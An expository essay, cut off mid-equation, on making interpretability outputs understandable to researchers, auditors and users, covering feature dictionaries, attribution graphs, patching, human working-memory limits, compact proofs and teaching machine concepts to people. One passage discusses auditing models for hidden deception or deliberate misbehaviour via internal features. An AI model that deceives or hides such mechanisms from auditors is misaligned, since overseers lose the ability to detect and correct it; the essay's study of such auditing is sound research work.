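# Making the extracted internals of AI models understandable to people: interfaces, visual analysis and how to test them

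## What is extracted from a model and who needs to read it

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Developers write the training procedure, but a network's internal workings emerge during training, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the trained model to learn how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: take the network apart into components, describe what the components do, and test whether the descriptions are right. By the paper's definition, people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

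Researchers can now extract millions of components from a single language model, together with the connections that led to a particular answer. *Extracted information* means anything a method has read out of a model, whether components, their activity, their connections or their effects. Under the definition above, understanding requires someone to read this information and then predict or do something they could not before. That depends on labels, screens and diagrams as much as on the extraction.

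### From tokens to a prediction

Most of these models are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 1,600 entries, and 48 layers revise it one after another.

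Every layer contains two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text (never from later ones), and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the vector after layer $\ell$ is the starting vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_k + m_k\right)$$

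$h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and of the MLP in layer $k$. The list of numbers at one layer and one position, $h_\ell$, is an *activation*. The running sum at a position is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information along by adding to it and reading from it. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. The residual stream is easier to interpret because it is a sum and can be split into its terms.

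After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2), then converts the scores into probabilities. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again. It also predicts the next token at every position of the input, but a chat window doesn't show these predictions.

### Neurons, features and the links between them

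The obvious component to look at is the *neuron*, a built-in unit of the network with a single activity value at each position. A neuron would be easy to describe if it were active only on the word "blue" and raising its activity pushed the output towards blue things. Unfortunately, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so each concept gets a direction that overlaps a little with others. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

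If concepts lie along directions, then directions are what one should look for. A *feature* is a direction in activation space that an auxiliary model has found and that ought to stand for one concept. The most common auxiliary model is the *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of a few features out of a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In this sum, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activity (zero or positive), and $b$ is a constant vector. Training balances the sum's closeness to $x$ against a penalty on total activity, which drives most of the $f_i$ to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

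One feature in the largest dictionary is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and less active on similar bridges and other monuments. Training identified it only by a number, 31164353. A person or a language model writes the *label*, a short description of what a neuron or feature responds to, afterwards. A *feature page* gathers the evidence about one feature on a screen, including example texts, activity statistics, affected outputs and the label. The dictionary behind such pages is an approximation that leaves out a good deal. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

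A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point, while a *transcoder* describes a step in its computation. The transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and approximates its output, with sparse features in between, so researchers can trace how the activity of one feature feeds into another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a transcoder with 30 million features across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the paper's prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

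Their *attribution graph* for this prompt shows which features influenced other features and the output. It contains a path from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote the word "Austin". Each step on the path is a *supernode*, a group of features that the researchers put together by hand because the features had related meanings and similar roles. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method, which substitutes the transcoder for the MLPs to create a "replacement model". The graph describes this replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about Claude itself.

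### Observing and intervening

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts methods by whether the researcher only observes a network or intervenes by changing something in it. According to Lincroft and colleagues, observation shows what a model represents, while intervention shows what it uses.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens*, a method of observation, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the unembedding step to an intermediate activation to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. The post runs GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After the words "GPT-3, an", the early predictions include "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", an early prediction is "oreceptor", and the layers converge on the correct "oregressive" only later. The blogger called the method a lens because it gives a partial view.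 *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails on some models, giving implausible readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and presents a version that learns a correction for each layer.

Even a sensible reading shows only that the information is present. Later layers may overwrite it or never use it. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers turn to *activation patching*, which replaces an activation in one run with the one from another run and checks whether the output changes. The model first processes a source prompt about the Eiffel Tower, then a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome". It then processes the target prompt again with one activation swapped in from the source run. In the demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for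 the activation at the token "Tower" in layer 20. Moving this activation into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer changes the answer to "Paris", so the activation was enough, in that context, to produce the other answer. If the answer had not changed, the relevant information would have been somewhere else. A single patch covers one layer, one position and one pair of prompts, so researchers normally test many of each.

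In *steering*, the experimenter sets a feature's activity higher or lower by hand, instead of copying it from a second run, and watches the output. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the Texas features, activated California features that they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and got the answer "Sacramento". This is better evidence for the Texas step than the graph alone, because the experiment ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. However, the model also has a "shortcut" to the answer that operates alongside the two-step route.

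### Extractable, faithful, understandable, useful

People who promote or criticise an interpretability tool often slide between four properties that come apart in practice.

Information is extractable if some method can read it out of the model. A standard way to show this is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as part of speech from the model's activations. High accuracy proves that something in the activations correlates with part of speech. But as Barez and colleagues point out, the probe may be relying on word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, and the model may use neither. A *faithful* explanation meets a harder standard because it must match what the model computes, whether or not anyone understands it.

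A complete printout of a model's weights and activations would be perfectly faithful, but no one could follow it. Attribution graphs have a milder form of this problem. They contain so many nodes and edges that researchers must prune and cluster them before they make sense, and every cut that helps the reader removes some of what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues call their published diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". An explanation can also be easy to understand but unfaithful, which is harder to notice because readers feel they have understood the model. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate how understandable their explanations are and pay less attention to faithfulness, which rewards persuasive explanations.

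An explanation that is faithful and that people understand may still not be useful. Researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, or find that the fix does not carry over to another model. Usefulness is measured by *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with a tool than without it or with a simpler one. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether agents gain similarly from tools for reading activations. The agents had to predict what a model would do in altered situations, and they did no better with the tools than with transcripts alone. A *prediction test*, in which people use an explanation to predict behaviour they have not seen, comes closest to Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding.

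### Three readers

Sharkey and colleagues expect interactive tools for model internals to serve engineers and researchers, auditors, and end users. These groups want different things from the same data.

Researchers typically ask how a behaviour arises. They study one prompt or a small family of prompts in depth, examining individual features and the links between them, then intervening to check the links. They can accept an interface that takes time to learn, as Lindsey and colleagues say theirs does. The same team got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a failure rate that researchers can tolerate when they are free to choose their case studies.

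An auditor wants to know whether a model has a hidden problem, such as a bias or a dangerous behaviour so rare that ordinary testing would miss it. This requires searching the whole dictionary across many kinds of input, then examining the few suspicious items in depth. Finding a feature for deception is weak evidence that a model deceives because, as Templeton and colleagues warn, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Failing to find one may be even weaker evidence that it doesn't. Sharkey and colleagues say the field would need substantial progress in both decomposing networks and describing their parts before anyone could claim that a model contains no mechanism for deliberate misbehaviour. A sparse autoencoder also leaves part of each activation unreconstructed. A researcher with a good account of the Dallas prompt can mostly ignore that part,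 but it could contain what an auditor is looking for, so an auditor's tool has to display what the search did not cover.

An ordinary user wants to know whether to rely on an answer, or whether the system tends to get that sort of question wrong. Sharkey and colleagues describe a proposed dashboard that would show, during a chat, which internal features are influencing the answers, and would warn the user if safety-relevant ones become active. A user can take in perhaps a handful of such signals, in everyday words, and has little use for the causal route behind them. Each signal must be reliably linked to behaviour the user will encounter, because the user cannot check it against the model. A feature page would therefore give the researcher too little, since it doesn't explain how one feature leads to another, and the user far too much. For the auditor, it would be one entry among millions.

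Most tools so far have served researchers. According to the history by Barez and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in 2014 and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. A year later, Karpathy and colleagues inspected neurons in recurrent networks, which process text one item at a time, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. The online journal *Distill* published visualisations of image features from 2017. Viewers for attention in transformers followed around 2019, and the logit lens was introduced in 2020 as heatmaps in a programming notebook. Sparse autoencoders then produced many more features to display, and Neuronpedia, an open platform, now offers these features and interactive attribution graphs in a browser. Tools for learners developed separately. Transformer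 Explainer runs a live GPT-2 in the browser to teach its architecture, but users cannot alter an activation. The makers of PatchLens, from 2026, describe it as the first browser tool to give non-experts both the logit lens and activation patching on research-scale models, which run on remote servers.

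## Judging how much of it a person can take in

Reading one million feature pages at 30 seconds each takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly four working years. Reading the pages for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 34 million features, would take nearly 50 working years, even if the reader skipped the features that were never active in the sample.

These pages describe features one at a time, but a model's behaviour comes from features acting together. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and one person spending 30 seconds on each would need about two million working years. Most of those pairs probably never interact in a way that matters, but someone still has to find the ones that do.

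Sarkar (2022) makes a similar calculation for training data in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* Fifty people checking the 14 million images in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, would need nearly 300 eight-hour days at 30 seconds an image. When the work is split this way, all the data gets checked but no one person has seen all of it. The same is true when a language model does the checking. Sarkar also points out that too much information overwhelms the reader of an explanation. If this limits how much an explanation can contain, explanations must leave out more as models grow.

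Narrower questions are more manageable. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in Claude 3 Sonnet, so a researcher could read the pages for all of them in two and a half hours. Going through every pair of those features would take another nine weeks.

### Whether a short description exists

A person can take in a long file if its contents can be stated briefly. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that anyone can do this for a network that performs a difficult task. A network that can learn to recognise objects is defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to follow. Training then sets millions of weights. Researchers have every weight and can compute every intermediate result, but they cannot explain how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog except by referring to the weights.

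The argument depends on whether a skill can be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, despite many instructional books. The rules for playing Go well are heavy-tailed, meaning that whichever few a player learns, the rest still hold a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to resemble Go because the world they learn from is full of particulars. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a network that knows them has to store them. Engineers can train small networks to imitate large ones, but for ImageNet they cannot readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and a network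 of that size is no more readable than the original.

This is a good argument against a short description from which someone could rebuild the whole network, but a weaker one against short descriptions of how the network uses what it has stored. A telephone directory can hardly be compressed, yet anyone can learn how to look up a number in it. Lillicrap and Kording themselves recommend studying architectures, learning rules and training objectives, which are compact, and they acknowledge that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet.

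Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an explanation cannot be both accurate and readable. For example, a network might approve mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred, with the network's weights, would tell the applicant nothing useful. Naming the top two would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits but only $2^N - 1$ shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten every string.

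The counting argument doesn't establish Yampolskiy's dilemma. Some strings are incompressible, but it doesn't follow that a particular network's decisions are among them, and trained weights are not random strings. The dilemma also depends on his demand for 100% accuracy. Suppose that income and debt alone would have led to the same decision for 97 of every 100 applicants. The lender could say so, and the explanation would be short and true. Without the demand for perfect accuracy, the dilemma becomes a trade-off, and the question is how much accuracy is lost for a given reduction in length.

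### What a shorter account costs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this trade-off on models small enough to check completely. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLPs, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average. For each model the researchers proved statements of the form

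$$\Pr\left[\text{output}(s) = \max(s)\right] \ge b$$

Here $s$ is a sequence of four numbers drawn at random, with every sequence equally likely, and $\max(s)$ is the correct answer. The model's accuracy is therefore guaranteed to be at least $b$. A proof is short if computing $b$ takes few arithmetic operations, and tight if $b$ is close to the true accuracy.

The longest proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. To shorten it, the researchers had to know how the models work. The models attend more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number that is one less, and then copy what they attend to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

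Gross and colleagues used the way these parts fit together to show that they didn't need to check most inputs. If a model is right on certain simplified versions of a sequence, containing at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original. Checking only the simplified sequences reduces the work by a factor of about four million and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. A shorter proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by grouping together the numbers well below the maximum, which get little attention, and assuming the worst case for them.

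| Proof | Operations | Free parameters left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee falls because the proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means removing the parts of the model it doesn't cover and checking that the behaviour remains. Gross and colleagues call their version "pessimal ablation" because it sets those parts to the most damaging values possible.

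The averaging step in the last two rows shows how one piece of knowledge about a model can pay off. Suppose the proof needs a minimum for $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ but cannot afford to check every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. Minimising the two terms separately is cheap but too pessimistic, because it can use one value of $y$ in $f$ and another in $g$. If $g$ barely depends on $z$, it helps to move its average over $z$, written $\bar g(y)$, into the first term:

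$$\min_{x,y,z}\left[f(x,y)+g(y,z)\right] \ge \min_{x,y}\left[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)\right] + \min_{y,z}\left[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)\right]$$

The remainder of the second term is small, so a mismatch in $y$ has little effect. Knowing which parts of the model barely vary doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

Accuracy also depended on how well the account fitted the model. Some proofs replaced the attention pattern with a simplified one based only on the size of the numbers. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to the simplified pattern, though results varied considerably. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to score the accuracy and simplicity of a mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

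Small errors were a harder problem. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case errors compounded to orders of magnitude more than the actual error, making the guarantee worthless. They suspect that often no short, human-readable explanation exists for why such errors don't build up in practice. This happened in a one-layer model on a toy task, and a large language model has many more places where it could happen. One remedy they suggest is settling for guarantees about typical cases.

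Length here is measured in computer operations, and nobody will read two million of them. A person can take in a one-line account, which is that the model attends to the largest number and copies it. This account predicts the answer 99.9% of the time. That is enough for someone who wants to know how the model works, but ruling out a rare failure also requires understanding the thousands of parameters that the account leaves unexplained.

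### Finding the parts that matter

Even when a short account exists, finding it may be infeasible. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study this for MLPs in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons. One of their problems is to find a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the full network $\mathcal{M}$ on a given input $x$, so that $C(x) = \mathcal{M}(x)$.

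Testing one candidate circuit is easy because it only requires running it, but 300 neurons have about $10^{90}$ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small circuit is NP-complete, which means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast method. The problem stays hard even if the network's depth is limited or the circuit is allowed to exceed the smallest one by a fixed number of neurons. Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons to remove or patch to change the output. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem falls into an even harder class, because checking a candidate also becomes difficult. This helps explain why a circuit can look faithful on the tested inputs and fail on others.

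Other questions are tractable. There are fast ways to find neurons that are active above some threshold on one set of inputs and below it on another, and to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains one neuron known to be essential. Its other neurons may be essential or may do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which removes components one by one as long as the behaviour barely changes, is well suited to finding such circuits. Someone reading its output should therefore not assume that every part shown is needed.

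These are worst-case results, covering every possible network, including contrived ones. They mean that, as far as anyone knows, no fast method works on every network, but they don't establish how hard any particular model is. Training offers an encouraging precedent. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights let a network with two hidden units and one output unit classify a given set of examples correctly. People still train enormous networks every day, because the cases they meet in practice are not the worst ones. Trained networks might likewise have a structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.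 They see some hope in translating the single-input problems into logical satisfiability, for which good solvers exist.

### How much people can hold at once

Once a tool has found the relevant parts, the number a reader has to consider together matters more than the total. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can consider together. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students who had experience with the kind of data involved. They looked at bar graphs of invented data and chose the verbal description that matched. For instance, a graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. A third variable could change that difference, and a fourth could change the effect of the third.

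The researchers kept the amount of text and the number of bars as equal as they could, for example by comparing a pair of two-way interactions with a single three-way one. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most people can take in.

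*The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory, gives a similar figure of three to five meaningful items for young adults. A meaningful item can contain a lot. The letters CIAFBINSA are three items to someone who knows the three American agencies and nine to someone who doesn't. Halford's graphs were about everyday things such as cakes, but the data and the interactions in them were invented, so the limit is probably less severe for an expert who already knows how the variables interact. Still, if ten features in an attribution graph jointly determine an eleventh, and each one's effect depends on the others, a reader would have to take in more than these participants could. The reader may not notice the overload. In an announcement of the results by the University of Queensland (2005), Halford warned that overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of the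 task and make the wrong decision, and the obvious way to simplify an attribution graph is to follow the thickest line.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people explanations written as short lists of if-then rules. The rules supposedly came from a system that recommended food or medicine to aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's situation would alter it. The researchers varied the length of the explanation, the number of newly defined concepts in it, and how often terms recurred.

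Harder explanations slowed people down but had little effect on accuracy. An earlier report on the same experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), estimates that each unit of length added 3.8 seconds in one domain and 3.3 in the other, and that each new concept added 8.4 and 4.6 seconds respectively. People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when a recurring combination of conditions was written out each time than when it had its own name, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

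These explanations were only a few lines long, so people could make up for difficulty by taking more time, which nobody could do with a million feature pages. The result about names also matters for interface design, because every label and supernode is a new concept for the reader. Learning a name takes effort, which may not be worthwhile if the name appears once but should be if the reader meets it hundreds of times.

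### Understanding in layers

The usual reply is that people can understand large systems without keeping every part in mind. A programmer, for example, can write for a processor without thinking about transistors. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, draws on the philosophy of science to describe mechanisms as nested. Each part is itself a mechanism with its own parts, and the explanation stops at whatever level the people asking find unproblematic.

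Grouping features into a hierarchy could greatly reduce how much a person has to read. If every group divides into four smaller groups, ten levels are enough for just over a million features. Someone going from the top to a single feature would read 40 descriptions, comparing no more than four at a time, which would take 20 minutes at 30 seconds per description. This only works if each description represents everything beneath it.

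Processors show both how well layers can work and how hard they are to recover. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used standard neuroscience methods to analyse the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely. Its 3,510 transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders, and the adders belong to an arithmetic unit that works on numbers held in registers. Jonas and Kording used a simulation to get the state of every transistor while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

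"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports disabling a chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 others were necessary for all three games. Another 186 were necessary for only one game, but they do general jobs such as addition, so it would be wrong to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for inferring influence correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method picked out the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory, which are real signals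 but reveal little about how the chip computes. None of the methods recovered the hierarchical description of the chip that students learn.

Interpretability researchers use similar methods. The example texts on a feature page show what a feature's activity correlates with, just as the brightness curves did for transistors, and ablation is the same experiment as disabling a transistor. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they could have made the chip perform one computation at a time, or had known to look for adders. Researchers can choose a language model's prompts freely, which helps them isolate a computation, but they have no circuit diagram showing what the model's equivalents of adders are.

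A chip can be understood in layers because engineers designed it that way. Each module has a few inputs and outputs, so what happens inside one rarely matters elsewhere. If features in every group of a network affected features in every other group, the reader would have to consider 500 billion pairs again. A module also has to do the same job wherever it appears, as an adder does in all three games. On the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku used a two-step route and a shortcut at once, so even a correct description of the Texas step explained only part of how it reached its answer. What each description leaves out must stay small as levels are added, which Gross and colleagues could not guarantee even within one layer. The modules also have to match concepts that people have or can learn.

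A system is also easier to take in if its parts are alike. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Lillicrap and Kording object that brain cells may each be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime of experience. The features of a language model also differ from one another because they come from learning about a varied world. Repeated small circuits would partly make up for this, because a reader who had understood one could recognise it elsewhere.

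Some networks have parts that meet these conditions. Rabiza's example is a circuit that detects curves in an image-recognition network, which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied in 2021. They aimed to understand it well enough to build the same algorithm into a new network from scratch, a much more demanding test than giving it a plausible label. But the circuit is a small part of one network, and nobody has a comparable hierarchy for a whole language model. Supernodes come closest, but each set covers only one prompt.

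A hierarchy would also help a researcher who knows roughly where to look more than an auditor searching for something hidden. The 20-minute route works for the researcher, but the auditor cannot skip a group just because its label sounds harmless, unless the label is guaranteed to cover everything inside. Without that guarantee, the auditor has to open every group, and a four-way hierarchy over a million features contains about 1.4 million descriptions.

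## Judging whether people have the concepts the model uses

A reader can keep an account with only four items in mind, but it won't help if they don't know what one of the items means. A chess beginner learns little from hearing that a program moved its knight to an outpost until a teacher explains that an outpost is a square enemy pawns cannot attack. A trained model may have learned some distinctions that no person has ever drawn, so there may be no one who can explain them.

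### Overlapping sets of concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two overlapping sets. $C_H$ contains the concepts a human reader understands, and $C_M$ contains the concepts the machine uses. If $C_M$ lay entirely inside $C_H$, the reader would only have to find out which familiar concept each component stood for. But the reader lacks some of the machine's concepts, $C_M \setminus C_H$. A good explanation may help the reader understand some of these. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the others *alien concepts*, which affect what the machine does but which people fundamentally cannot understand.

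Chess gives some idea of how far a model's concepts overlap with people's, because players have been naming chess concepts for centuries. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many of these concepts can be read out of the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned only by playing against itself. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They describe this as a drift toward alien representations, but the deeper layers could also hold the same concepts in a form the detectors missed.

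Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are rare or unimportant. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour, and in its weak form, most of it. Both forms cover only systems "within some explanatory complexity class", which the paper leaves undefined. People may take as long as they need and use notes and other tools, so limits of memory don't count against the principle. But the explanation has to be fairly short. Its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and shouldn't depend on the number of inputs.

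The principle requires only that people could learn the machine's concepts from the right explanation, even if they don't have those concepts now. This makes it hard to refute, because a failed attempt to teach a concept may only mean that the explanation was bad. One important concept that nobody could ever learn would refute the strong form. Testing the weak form also requires a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for either form and ask others to formalise and prove them. They say that a convincing case against the weak form should make interpretability researchers reconsider their direction. Short of a proof, the best evidence against the weak form would be many concepts that clearly drive a model's behaviour and that other models learn easily from examples, but that capable people fail to learn despite long and varied teaching.

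### Whether existing words are enough

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and models divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. Calling it the "sentiment neuron" encourages readers to assume that it matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word, such as $\text{sentiment}_M$, would remind them that the differences are still unknown. People can also combine new words with old ones, as they combined "house" and "boat" into "houseboat". Words that survive in a language tend to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to be worth having, as "doomscrolling" is.

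One objection is that larger models will converge on human concepts anyway. Hewitt and his co-authors reply that the gap may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, but should widen as models overtake them. Another objection is that a longer description in ordinary words would do. They concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to use. This concedes a lot, because if a paragraph of ordinary English can convey the concept, existing vocabulary is enough to understand it and the new word is a convenient abbreviation. It may not be convenient at first, since new names slowed readers down in the experiments by Lage and colleagues. Hewitt and his co-authors also accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

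To train a new word into a model, the researchers add a token $w$ to the vocabulary and give it a starting vector $E_w$. They write prompts $x$ that contain the word, and pair each prompt with a response they want, $y_c$, and one they don't, $y_r$. Training then adjusts the vector to solve

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model learns to favour the wanted responses over the unwanted ones. Everything else stays frozen, so the model processes prompts without the new word exactly as before.

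In the first demonstration, the word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Gemma, a small open model from Google, never met these limits on the test prompts when asked in ordinary English, but met them much more often with the new word. The second word, which stood for diversity, was tested by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and much more likely to include the target.

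Both words conveyed a human concept to the model. Understanding a model requires conveying its concepts to people, and only a third demonstration attempted this. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Responses to requests for "extremely good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scoring, against 3.2 for "extremely not good". The researchers noticed effusive, rich language in a tiramisu recipe produced with the word. This helped them understand the model a little, but the observation came from reading an example and was easy to put in existing words. None of the demonstrations tested whether having the new word helped a person predict the model's behavior.

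In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. They then asked Gemma questions about each word, had a stronger model condense its answers into a description, and replaced the word in the prompt with that description. In this "plug-in evaluation", the descriptions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

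One of the synonyms Gemma gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median for Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A person who saw the label "lack" would not guess that it meant brevity, even though the label passes a causal test on two models. Plug-in evaluation therefore measures whether a description has the right effect on a model, and researchers have to test separately whether people understand it.

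The same paper trained a word for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer, a property with no everyday name. Requests using the word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Someone could use the word to get these responses without being able to recognise one.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

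The most direct evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero without deciding beforehand what to look for, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search leaves a record of the line of play it preferred and of lines it considered worse. For each concept, the researchers looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that satisfies

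$$v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

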